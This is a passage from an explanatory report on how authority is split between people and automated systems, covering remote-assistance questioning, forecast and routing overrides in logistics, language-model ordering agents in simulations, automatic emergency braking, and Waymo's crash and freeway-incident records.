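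If that limit also held for remote assistants, a person who needs 30 seconds per request should handle no more than 84 an hour, even though there is time for 120. During a surge like the one described earlier, every agent has a queue and would be busy 100% of the time. A staffing model that treats p_h as constant would then underestimate both errors and waiting. Missile operators' work is very different from helping stopped taxis, so a company should measure its own limit before relying on this one.

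### How the form of the question affects the answer

A stopped vehicle could ask its human assistant an open question ("What should I do?"), offer several paths to choose from, or propose one path and ask for a yes or no. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared similar designs by having 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather. One group sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out the consequences. A second group could set limits and ask the computer to find a route within them. For the third group, the computer also suggested a route without being asked.

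When the computer's suggestion was poor, pilots who saw it at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who did not, even though both groups had the same tools for exploring alternatives. Seeing the suggestion first seems to have changed how they looked at the weather, so their check of it was no longer independent.

A yes-or-no question is the fastest for a remote assistant to answer but, on this evidence, the most likely to lead them to approve a bad path. Offering several paths makes it clear that there are alternatives, but the right one, which may be to stay put, can still be missing. An open question takes the longest to answer and gets the most independent response. It would make sense to use yes-or-no questions for simple matters, such as whether an object is an empty bag. When a mistake could hurt someone, it would make sense to have the assistant describe the scene or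 draw a path before seeing the system's proposal. The flight-planning result supports this only indirectly, since the pilots had minutes to decide and a remote assistant may have seconds.

### Limits of the experiments

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Kuehn and colleagues report that takeover times from simulators correlate well with those from real vehicles, but two sets of times can correlate well even if one is consistently longer. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average across the mostly simulated studies. The people in those cars were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, which would explain part of the difference.

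Short sessions may hide the effects of long use. Each drive in the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues lasted about five minutes, and Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds. People were about a second faster on their second takeover, but a driver whose car requests a takeover once a month may never get that benefit. Drowsiness probably worsens performance further, but Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness and the length of the automated drive out of their analysis because so few papers recorded them.

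Experimenters can't wait for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trips, so they schedule one, which probably makes people look better at catching errors than they are at work. In *Rare items often go missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images similar to baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

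Participants may be more careful than usual because they know they are being watched, as the accountability experiment suggests, or less careful because they know the experimenters will keep them safe. Many are also not typical users. Gold and colleagues tested car-company employees with an average age of under 28, and Skitka and colleagues tested students. These problems affect individual times and error rates more than comparisons between groups in the same experiment, such as drivers with and without their hands on the wheel.

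A company can measure how often its own staff approve wrong proposals by borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check during normal work. A remote-assistance centre could mix recorded scenes with proposals known to be wrong into its assistants' queues, without sending the answers to any vehicle, and count how many of these proposals they approve at the end of a night shift.

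## Field studies of people overriding logistics software

Logistics companies record what their software recommended, what staff did instead and often what happened next, so researchers can study overrides that staff make in their everyday work. In the best of these field studies, chance determined whether a case followed the software's recommendation or the person's decision, so the two groups were otherwise alike.

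### Orders, routes and loads at the acting step

In logistics, the acting step usually releases something, such as an order to a supplier or a lorry from a yard.

| Action | System executes | AI-assisted human executes | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order | The software sends the order at midnight | A planner cuts forty pallets to thirty and releases the order | The order waits for approval past the supplier's deadline |
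| Route | An automated delivery van follows the new route | A driver sees the planned stops and visits them in a different order | The driver leaves out a stop |
| Load plan | Robots bring pallets to the lorry and load them | A loader follows the plan but moves one heavy pallet | Loading waits until someone has weighed a pallet |
| Dispatch | The software assigns the trip and releases the vehicle | A dispatcher gives the trip to a different driver | The lorry stays in the yard |

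A delivery log may show managers a failed attempt when the agent took no action. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) cites research by Arora and colleagues on delivery agents who marked parcels as failed deliveries without attempting them. They did so when earlier attempts at the address had failed, when the customer was unlikely to complain, and when a delivery the next day was likely to succeed.

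### When a held load is safe

Holding a shipment is usually much safer than stopping a vehicle in traffic, because the result is a late delivery and perhaps an empty shelf. Under the expected-cost rule, stopping and waiting for a person both do little harm, so a company can ask a person to decide more often.

In most depots, releasing a load that should have been held is more dangerous than holding one that should have been released. Some goods are exceptions. A held delivery of insulin may harm a patient, and chilled food can spoil in a trailer whose refrigeration has failed.

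When lorries carry hazardous goods, software that fills them efficiently might put together two chemicals that react if they leak, or choose a road tunnel closed to that cargo. The software can avoid these mistakes only if someone has entered the right hazard class.

A dispatch program that adds a stop to a route also adds to the driver's fatigue, and the law limits driving hours. In the European Union, a lorry driver may normally drive for 9 hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after 4.5 hours of driving. In the United States, the usual limit is 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty.

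An overloaded lorry needs more distance to stop and is harder to control. Each axle also has its own legal weight limit, and removing pallets from behind the rear axle shifts weight onto the front one. A lorry that left the depot within its limits may therefore exceed one of them after a few deliveries.

In a warehouse, the dangerous action is often restarting the robots. Suppose a worker walks into the robots' aisle to pick up a fallen box, and the robots stop. The software might restart them quickly because orders are late, but they should stay still until someone confirms that the aisle is empty.

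### Overriding decisions about stock

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could overrule the software and keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%.

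The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. This pattern held when the researchers assumed that the cost of holding stock was lower or higher than the retailer's own figure.

A likely explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its alternators fail, while the software has only a few months of low sales data. For an old product, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows, so an override may come from reluctance to give up on the product. A retailer that looked only at the average effect of overrides would abolish them and lose the gains on growing products. It could instead allow overrides only for those products.

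Supermarket managers also seem to have known something that was missing from their software. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five stores of one chain. The managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. How often they did this depended on characteristics of the product, such as its shelf space and its case size relative to daily demand.

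The software did not account for the work of unpacking and shelving goods, or for the extra sales from fuller shelves. The managers appear to have corrected for both by moving orders. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it did better than the managers, spreading the work more evenly with a similar amount of stock. The overrides were therefore most useful as evidence of what the software lacked, and managers had less reason to change each order by hand once the software included that knowledge.

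Similar behaviour can look like a fault when researchers use a different measure. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports another field experiment with store managers, who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The paper gives behavioural bias as one reason. A manager who moves a delivery away from Saturday might be biased or might be sparing an overworked team, and an analyst can't tell which from stock levels alone.

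Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul reviewed research in several industries and concluded that departing from an algorithm's advice generally lowers performance. They cite an exception, a field experiment by Kawaguchi in which workers stocking vending machines often ignored the recommended products and did no worse. The workers followed the recommendations more often when the algorithm took their own beliefs into account.

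### The size and direction of a change

People can also change an order indirectly by changing the demand forecast behind it. They do this before the acting step, but if the ordering software accepts the new forecast without another check, the forecaster has in effect decided how much to buy.

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. People had adjusted 75% of the forecasts overall and 91% at the food company. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

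*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a peer-reviewed analysis of the four companies' data, reported that small adjustments often made forecasts worse. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, and lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. Over a third of the upward adjustments moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If these three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

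Large changes probably did better because people had better reasons for making them. A forecaster who halves a forecast may have to explain it to a senior manager, so they are likely to have solid news, such as a cancelled contract. Telling staff to make bigger changes would therefore not help, because the improvement comes from the news. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales encourage. They also found that people readily invented explanations for random movements in sales.

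The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than likely sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. That number is too high as a sales forecast but may be a sensible amount of stock. Nobody at the company had defined which of the two the number meant, or worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

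Workload limited what the retailer's forecasters could do. Four people were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, of which they adjusted about 8%. Reviewing every forecast in a 40-hour week would have left them about 22 seconds for each. Even the dedicated meetings at other companies may not have given every product equal attention. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings adjusted more of the early items and accepted the later ones with little scrutiny.

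A company can learn which overrides help only if it records the reason for each one. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to do so, but none of the four they observed did it effectively.

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) based *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* on a field experiment covering about 1,888 retail products. They distinguish full automation from forms of collaboration that give people a larger role, and propose that time horizon and uncertainty are critical to forecast accuracy. If so, forecasting tomorrow's milk sales may call for a different arrangement than forecasting next winter's heater sales.

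### Packing instructions at Alibaba

Workers sometimes override an instruction because following it takes effort. In warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, workers receive software instructions on which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

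The researchers distinguish two reasons workers override packing software. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software doesn't, and finds a better solution. The worker might see, for example, that a fragile vase needs padding. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. The software may have found the only way to fit nine items in a small box, but a worker with a queue of orders may not have time to reproduce it and takes a larger box.

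The researchers then changed the software to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new program, workers moved 23.8% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the new program, compared with 29.5% under the old one. Average packing time for the targeted packages was 4.5% lower under the new program.

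About four-fifths of the switching continued, so the program predicted only part of what the workers did. Still, the experiment suggests that a high override rate can indicate impractical instructions. A company that forbade overrides would leave its workers struggling with the small boxes.

### Delivery drivers who leave the planned route

Natarajan and colleagues classify route planning as a task to automate because it needs little human input, and driving in dense city traffic as a task for a person with software assistance. Delivery work blurs this division because the driver often does the final planning.

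In a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips compared planned and actual routes for a year of deliveries by a large soft-drink company. Crews changed the order of stops on 75.1% of the 55,525 routes. American crews changed 79.8% of their routes and Mexican crews 45.8%, but the changes added only 1.7% to the distance of the changed routes in the United States, compared with 12.1% in Mexico. Routes with more customers had more changes and a larger percentage increase in distance.

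Li and Phillips conclude that the changes added no economic value. That is a strong conclusion to draw from distance alone, particularly because they measured straight lines between stops, which leaves out traffic, parking and closed shops. They also removed depots and months with no recorded changes, assuming the records were faulty. If some of those crews did follow the plan, the true rate of change was lower.

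The losses look far larger in Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's study of 1.4 million parcels delivered in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict travel times, calculated the fastest order of stops, and compared it with what the couriers did. The median courier route was predicted to take 54% longer than the optimum. The average was higher, at 91%, because some routes were very long.

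The couriers chose the calculated next stop more often than any other single option, but physical closeness influenced their choices even more. They preferred a nearby stop even when a longer drive would have saved time later. The preference was stronger during rush hour and when many parcels remained, and inexperienced couriers lost the most time. The couriers seem to have been simplifying a hard problem. Their actual travel times were typically well above the prediction, which counts against the possibility that they were using private knowledge of traffic.

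Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the optimal routes themselves and did not know what navigation help the couriers had, so the study shows how couriers' routes differ from a theoretical best route but not how they respond to advice. The calculation also minimised travel time, whereas a courier may have had good reason to wait until an office opened.

Planners have increasingly treated these departures as information. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists reasons expert drivers may leave the shortest route, including good parking, fuel stations, narrow streets and slow traffic. In 2021, Amazon and MIT held a competition to learn from such choices. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), they gave entrants stop sequences that experienced Amazon drivers had followed, so that their software could learn to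 produce similar ones.

A planner can use such software to find out why drivers deviate from the plan. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) suggests comparing the driver's predicted sequence with the conventional plan, then adjusting either the planning procedure or the drivers' incentives. For instance, if drivers always postpone one street until after 9 o'clock, the planner might discover a school there. The software can also quickly propose a new sequence when a road closes.

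However, copying drivers has drawbacks. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) notes that a driver's changes may use more fuel and time, and may conflict with the order in which staff packed the van. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the Amazon competition for leaving out total cost and argues for considering cost and preferences together. A program trained to imitate the Shanghai couriers would probably learn their bias towards the nearest stop along with any useful knowledge. It could also learn unsafe habits, such as double-parking on a busy road to save a minute.

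### Profit, time and injury

These studies measured profit, stock, forecast accuracy, distance and working time, so they can't show whether overrides made anyone safer. If a dispatcher keeps ten lorries in the yard during an ice storm, the company's records will show ten late deliveries but not any crash the decision prevented.

Larger samples would help only if they were enormous. If a serious crash occurs once in 100,000 trips and a dispatcher's power to refuse loads halves that rate, an experiment would need nearly 5 million trips with the power and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At that crash rate, the expected number of serious crashes in the 55,525 soft-drink routes would be about 0.6. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting more common warning signs, such as vehicles leaving overweight or drivers exceeding their permitted hours.

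Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Ibanez and Toffel, which found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations at the end of the working day and when an inspection was likely to run past it. A dispatcher deciding whether to hold a doubtful load ten minutes before the end of a shift has a similar reason to release it. The profit studies don't estimate how often this happens.

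### Language-model agents that place orders

Recent research has given these decisions to agents built on large language models, which are trained on text and can also operate other software. Much of it uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players act as a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each orders from the player above, and orders and goods take time to arrive. The game tends to produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become large swings at the factory because each player orders extra for fear of running out.

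*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) replaced every player in a simulation with an AI agent, so the system executed each order. Agents without special adaptation could be efficient on average, but occasionally their ordering decisions led to high costs for the whole supply chain.

Average cost can mislead a buyer of such a system. Suppose, for example, that human planners cost a company 1,200 a week, while agents cost 900 in 99 weeks out of 100 and 20,000 in the other. The agents are cheaper on average, at 1,091 a week, but a small supplier might not survive the 20,000 week. A cap on the size of any single order could prevent the worst cases while keeping nearly all the savings.

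*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a clear bullwhip effect among language-model agents, even when demand was transparent. The agents' orders varied much less than those of people in earlier experiments. This lower variation does not rule out occasional very expensive decisions, since a group of agents can be steadier than people in most runs and still fail badly in a few.

Giving agents more information does not ensure they use it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated a Beer Game experiment in which players could see one another's stock. In nearly every position, agents built on Llama and Qwen models failed to use this information to steady their orders. Agents near the factory have a harder task because they receive distorted orders and old information. Their failures can disrupt the whole chain even when the retailer's agent responds well. Newer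 models may do better, but a company that tests an agent in one shop would still learn little about how it behaves at a central warehouse.

Language models can also override other software, which requires the same judgments a human planner makes. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested combinations of language models and conventional ordering formulas. In one case, for a strap top sold by H&M, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as already on the way. The model identified several shipments as long overdue, treated them as lost, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 units.

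Like the best human overrides, this one was useful because it took account of something the formula ignored. The paper also describes a case of overfitting, in which a model treated chance variation as a real pattern, much as the British forecasters did. In a real depot, overdue goods may still arrive, and the depot would then receive both the old order and the new one. A planner could ring the carrier to find out, and so could an agent if the company gave it the means.

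The range of tests is growing. *AIM-Bench* (2025) lets agents make complete restocking decisions in five simulated settings with uncertain demand, delivery times or trading partners, and scores them on measures such as cost and how often they run out of stock. *Factory-simulator* (2026) compares many such environments, including some where agents negotiate or share information with one another. The scores it lists are mostly costs, rewards and differences from a calculated best solution.

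All these agents placed orders in simulations, and none had to decide whether a tired driver should leave the depot. The results support limiting what an ordering agent may execute by itself, but they provide almost no evidence on whether an agent would respect a weight limit when a customer is waiting.

### An escalation rule and three deliveries

A dispatch office could combine the three outcomes in one rule. Suppose its software can send new routes straight to drivers. Before it changes a route, it makes these checks in order:

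1. If the trip would break a legal limit, it holds the load and alerts a dispatcher.
2. If the change adds no more than €40 and no more than 30 minutes, it sends the new route by itself.
3. In every other case, it asks the dispatcher.

One morning, road closures affect three deliveries. The figures are invented, apart from the EU's normal limit of 9 hours' driving a day.

| Delivery | Added cost | Added time | Driving time after the change | Outcome |
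|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, van on the road | €8 | 12 minutes | 5 hours | The system reroutes the van |
| Chilled food, lorry on the road | €35 | 95 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes | The system asks the dispatcher |
| Bottled water, lorry in the yard | €6 | 20 minutes | 9 hours 10 minutes | The system holds the load |

The parcel van is the easiest case to decide. The forecasting research suggests people add little by reviewing small changes, and a dispatcher who had to approve every 12-minute detour would have less time for the other two deliveries.

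The chilled food costs little to reroute but would arrive more than an hour and a half late. The dispatcher can ring the supermarket, learn that its loading bay closes at six, and send the lorry to another branch. If the dispatcher doesn't answer, the lorry stays on its old route and joins the queue at the closure. The dispatcher therefore has to answer by the time the lorry reaches the last exit before the closure. A lorry 20 kilometres from that exit, travelling at 80 km/h, reaches it in 15 minutes. The company has to choose what the lorry does if no answer has come by then, and for chilled food the detour is probably better than the queue.

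The water lorry shows why the legal check comes first. Its detour is the cheapest of the three and well within both limits, so a tool that checked only cost and delay would have sent it. Holding it in the yard endangers nobody, and the dispatcher can assign a second driver or remove a stop. EU rules also allow a driver to extend the day to 10 hours twice a week, so the trip may be legal if the driver has an extension left, which the tool should check in the driver's records. If the tool has held a lorry because of a wrong weight, someone should reweigh the lorry and correct the figure, since a button for ignoring the limit would also work when the figure was right.

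The same closure is harder to handle if the water lorry is already on the road. Suppose the driver has driven for 8 hours and has 70 minutes left on the new route. The software can't hold a moving lorry, so it has to direct the driver to a suitable parking place within the hour left before the driving limit. EU rules let a driver exceed the limit as far as necessary to reach one, if this doesn't endanger road safety. Leaving a margin before departure is much better, because the load is still easy to hold then.

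Repeated small changes would also get past the rule as written. Four 25-minute detours would each pass the second check, but together they would make the delivery 100 minutes late. The software should measure cost and delay from the original plan, so that the second detour goes to the dispatcher.

The company still has to find out whether €40 and 30 minutes are good limits. A high approval rate would not show that they are, because dispatchers may be approving requests without much thought. The company could run a better test, based on the car-parts retailer's experiment. For delays between 30 and 45 minutes, it would let the software act alone in a random 15% of cases, ask a dispatcher in the rest, and compare the results after a few months. Legal holds would be excluded.

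## Operating records of vehicles that act without asking

A depot can hold a doubtful load while someone checks it, but a car closing on stopped traffic can't wait for a person to decide. Carmakers and driverless-taxi companies therefore let software act alone in some situations, and many millions of vehicles on public roads now work this way. Their operating records include many real crashes, which the experiments lacked. But the records are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because nobody randomly assigned trips to human drivers or software.

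### From detection to braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most common case of a vehicle acting without anyone's consent. Cameras and radar monitor the road ahead, and when a collision is imminent, the system generally warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not respond appropriately (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*).

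The system doesn't ask because a driver may take too long to respond. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 100 km/h, and the warning sounds 3 seconds before impact, when the lorry is 83 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop, so the driver has about 1.3 seconds to start braking. The distracted drivers whom Gold and colleagues gave 5 seconds of warning took 2.06 seconds on average. A driver that slow would hit the lorry at nearly 70 km/h, but software that starts braking 48 metres from the lorry can still stop the car in time.

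The driver keeps some authority during the braking. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in cars and vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. The US standard will not permit switching the system off altogether, except in limited police use, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. Being able to interrupt the braking may be of little use in practice, since most people in the simulator test described earlier failed to override needless braking.

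### Crashes avoided and needless braking

Crash records support what Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis implied, that automatic braking should prevent more crashes than a warning. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared police-reported crashes of the same models with and without each system. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. The 23-point difference is only a rough measure of the benefit of letting the car brake without the driver, because the two systems came from different carmakers and buyers who choose safety options may drive more carefully.

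Newer systems seem to do slightly better. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US government, reported 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes for 2015–2017 models with automatic braking and 52% fewer for 2021–2023 models.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less consistent. Cicchino found in 2022 that systems able to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. Recent tests by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, suggest that some of these weaknesses remain, with Jacob reporting that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

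Automatic brakes also sometimes activate when they aren't needed. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and it is still open, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles, truckers said the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve had set off the brakes. Eighteen complaints can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many drivers didn't complain or how often the same trucks braked correctly. But a needless stop in traffic is the kind of serious false alarm that led the earlier comparison to favour leaving the decision to the person.

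### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, would require automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

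On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Jacob points out that the existing deadlines stand unless the agency completes the rulemaking, although some trade publications reported the extension as settled. NHTSA argues that some vehicles might fail the standard and become impossible to sell. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

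The no-contact test is difficult because a car has to commit to braking early, when the evidence is weaker. On the figures above, stopping fully from 62 mph means committing at least 48 metres away, with weaker evidence than the car would have at 20 metres. A carmaker could pass by making the system brake more readily, but this would cause more needless stops, so the standard also includes tests for false activation.

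Most new vehicles already have some form of automatic emergency braking. On 2 December 2026, IIHS confirmed that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge had met it, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* (2026). But a system could qualify by cutting only 10 mph from the car's speed in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

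Emergency braking takes over for a second or two, while a driverless taxi makes every driving decision on the trip. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes of Waymo vehicles with a benchmark for human drivers. The study included 56.7 million miles that the vehicles drove with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025. The Waymo data came from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human benchmark came from crash data matched to the same places, road types and vehicle types.

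Waymo's vehicles were in significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag, or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where 96% fewer crashes caused a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Airbag deployments are a useful measure because people often fail to report minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, but some types are so rare that a difference could easily have gone undetected.

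Waymo employees wrote the paper, and the company supplied the mileage. A 2024 analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re provides a partly independent check, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 2 bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 predicted from Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Because the two studies measure harm differently, their agreement makes it unlikely that the whole advantage is due to how people report crashes.

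Waymo's more recent figures are similar. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (TNW, 2026) reports the company's claim of 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 92% reduction, over more than 170 million miles. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

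The number of crashes can grow even when the crash rate is low. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, while its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

These records don't isolate the machine's own decisions. The crash rate also reflects Waymo's limits on where its vehicles may go and the help they can request from remote staff. A fleet with 7 crashes in a year might have had 25 without that help, or it might still have had 7. To find out which, a company would have to record, before staff answer each request, what the vehicle would have done on its own, and then estimate the outcome in simulation.

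The peer-reviewed data also end ten months before November 2025, when Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about freeways, though they are good evidence about city streets.

### Driverless trucks

The public record for trucks is much smaller. Aurora started driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 and announced that October that it had passed 100,000 driverless miles. That total included trips on which an observer sat in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

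Large trucks with human drivers are in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the United States. At that rate, they would have 0.0017 fatal crashes in 100,000 miles, so a perfect record over that distance is no evidence that a truck is less likely to kill people. A company would need about 176 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its trucks do better. California requires 500,000 test miles of heavy vehicles at each phase before deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That is enough to detect whether a truck often brakes for shadows, but not whether it kills slightly more people than a human driver would.

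A driverless truck's mistakes can also do more harm. In a lawsuit against California's rules, announced in August (Teamsters, 2026), the truck drivers' union argues that the dangers seen with Waymo grow when vehicles are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speed. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but it is plainly right that such vehicles carry more momentum. The industry's main counterargument is that software doesn't get tired, but no published record is yet long enough to show whether that advantage outweighs the added danger.

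### Braking in Santa Monica, instructions from Michigan

In one collision, authority passed from software to a person within a few minutes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

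After the system braked, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911. The agent later directed the vehicle to the kerb, and the system carried out the move. The vehicle stayed there until the police arrived.

Waymo says the vehicle slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). At 8 m/s², that takes about 0.6 seconds, which is too short for an agent to read a question, let alone answer it. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard to require an on-board system that controls the brakes in vehicles without manual controls. A system that could only send braking signals from outside the vehicle would not be allowed, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

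People could still have influenced the outcome beforehand by limiting the vehicle's speed. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Under constant braking, stopping distance depends on the square of speed, so a vehicle travelling below about 15.9 mph could have stopped completely in the distance this one took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. This rough calculation relies on Waymo's figure and ignores the girl's own movement, and neither NTSB nor NHTSA has finished investigating. But it suggests that the useful human decision was a speed rule for the area outside schools at drop-off time, which someone could have set months earlier.

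### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The same fleet's freeway record looks quite different from its average. Waymo described the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June. In April, vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. In May, vehicles in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The report attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

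Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers on one of the May rides. According to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and lights while police pursued it, and that the couple thought they would die. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

According to an amended filing of 2 July that NHTSA published, the remedy improves recognition of construction zones, gives higher priority to avoiding them, and lowers speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in one. Vehicles began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Waymo did not finish installing the new software on all of them until 29 June.

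More incidents followed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the counts from the next recall.

| Date in 2026 | What the vehicles did | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Entered planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June |
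| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 6 November | One tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 | Officers blocked it with their cars |
| 9 November | Three entered closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

In a traffic break, police cars hold back all lanes so that the road ahead can be cleared, in this case of debris. The driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 eventually stayed behind the police cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

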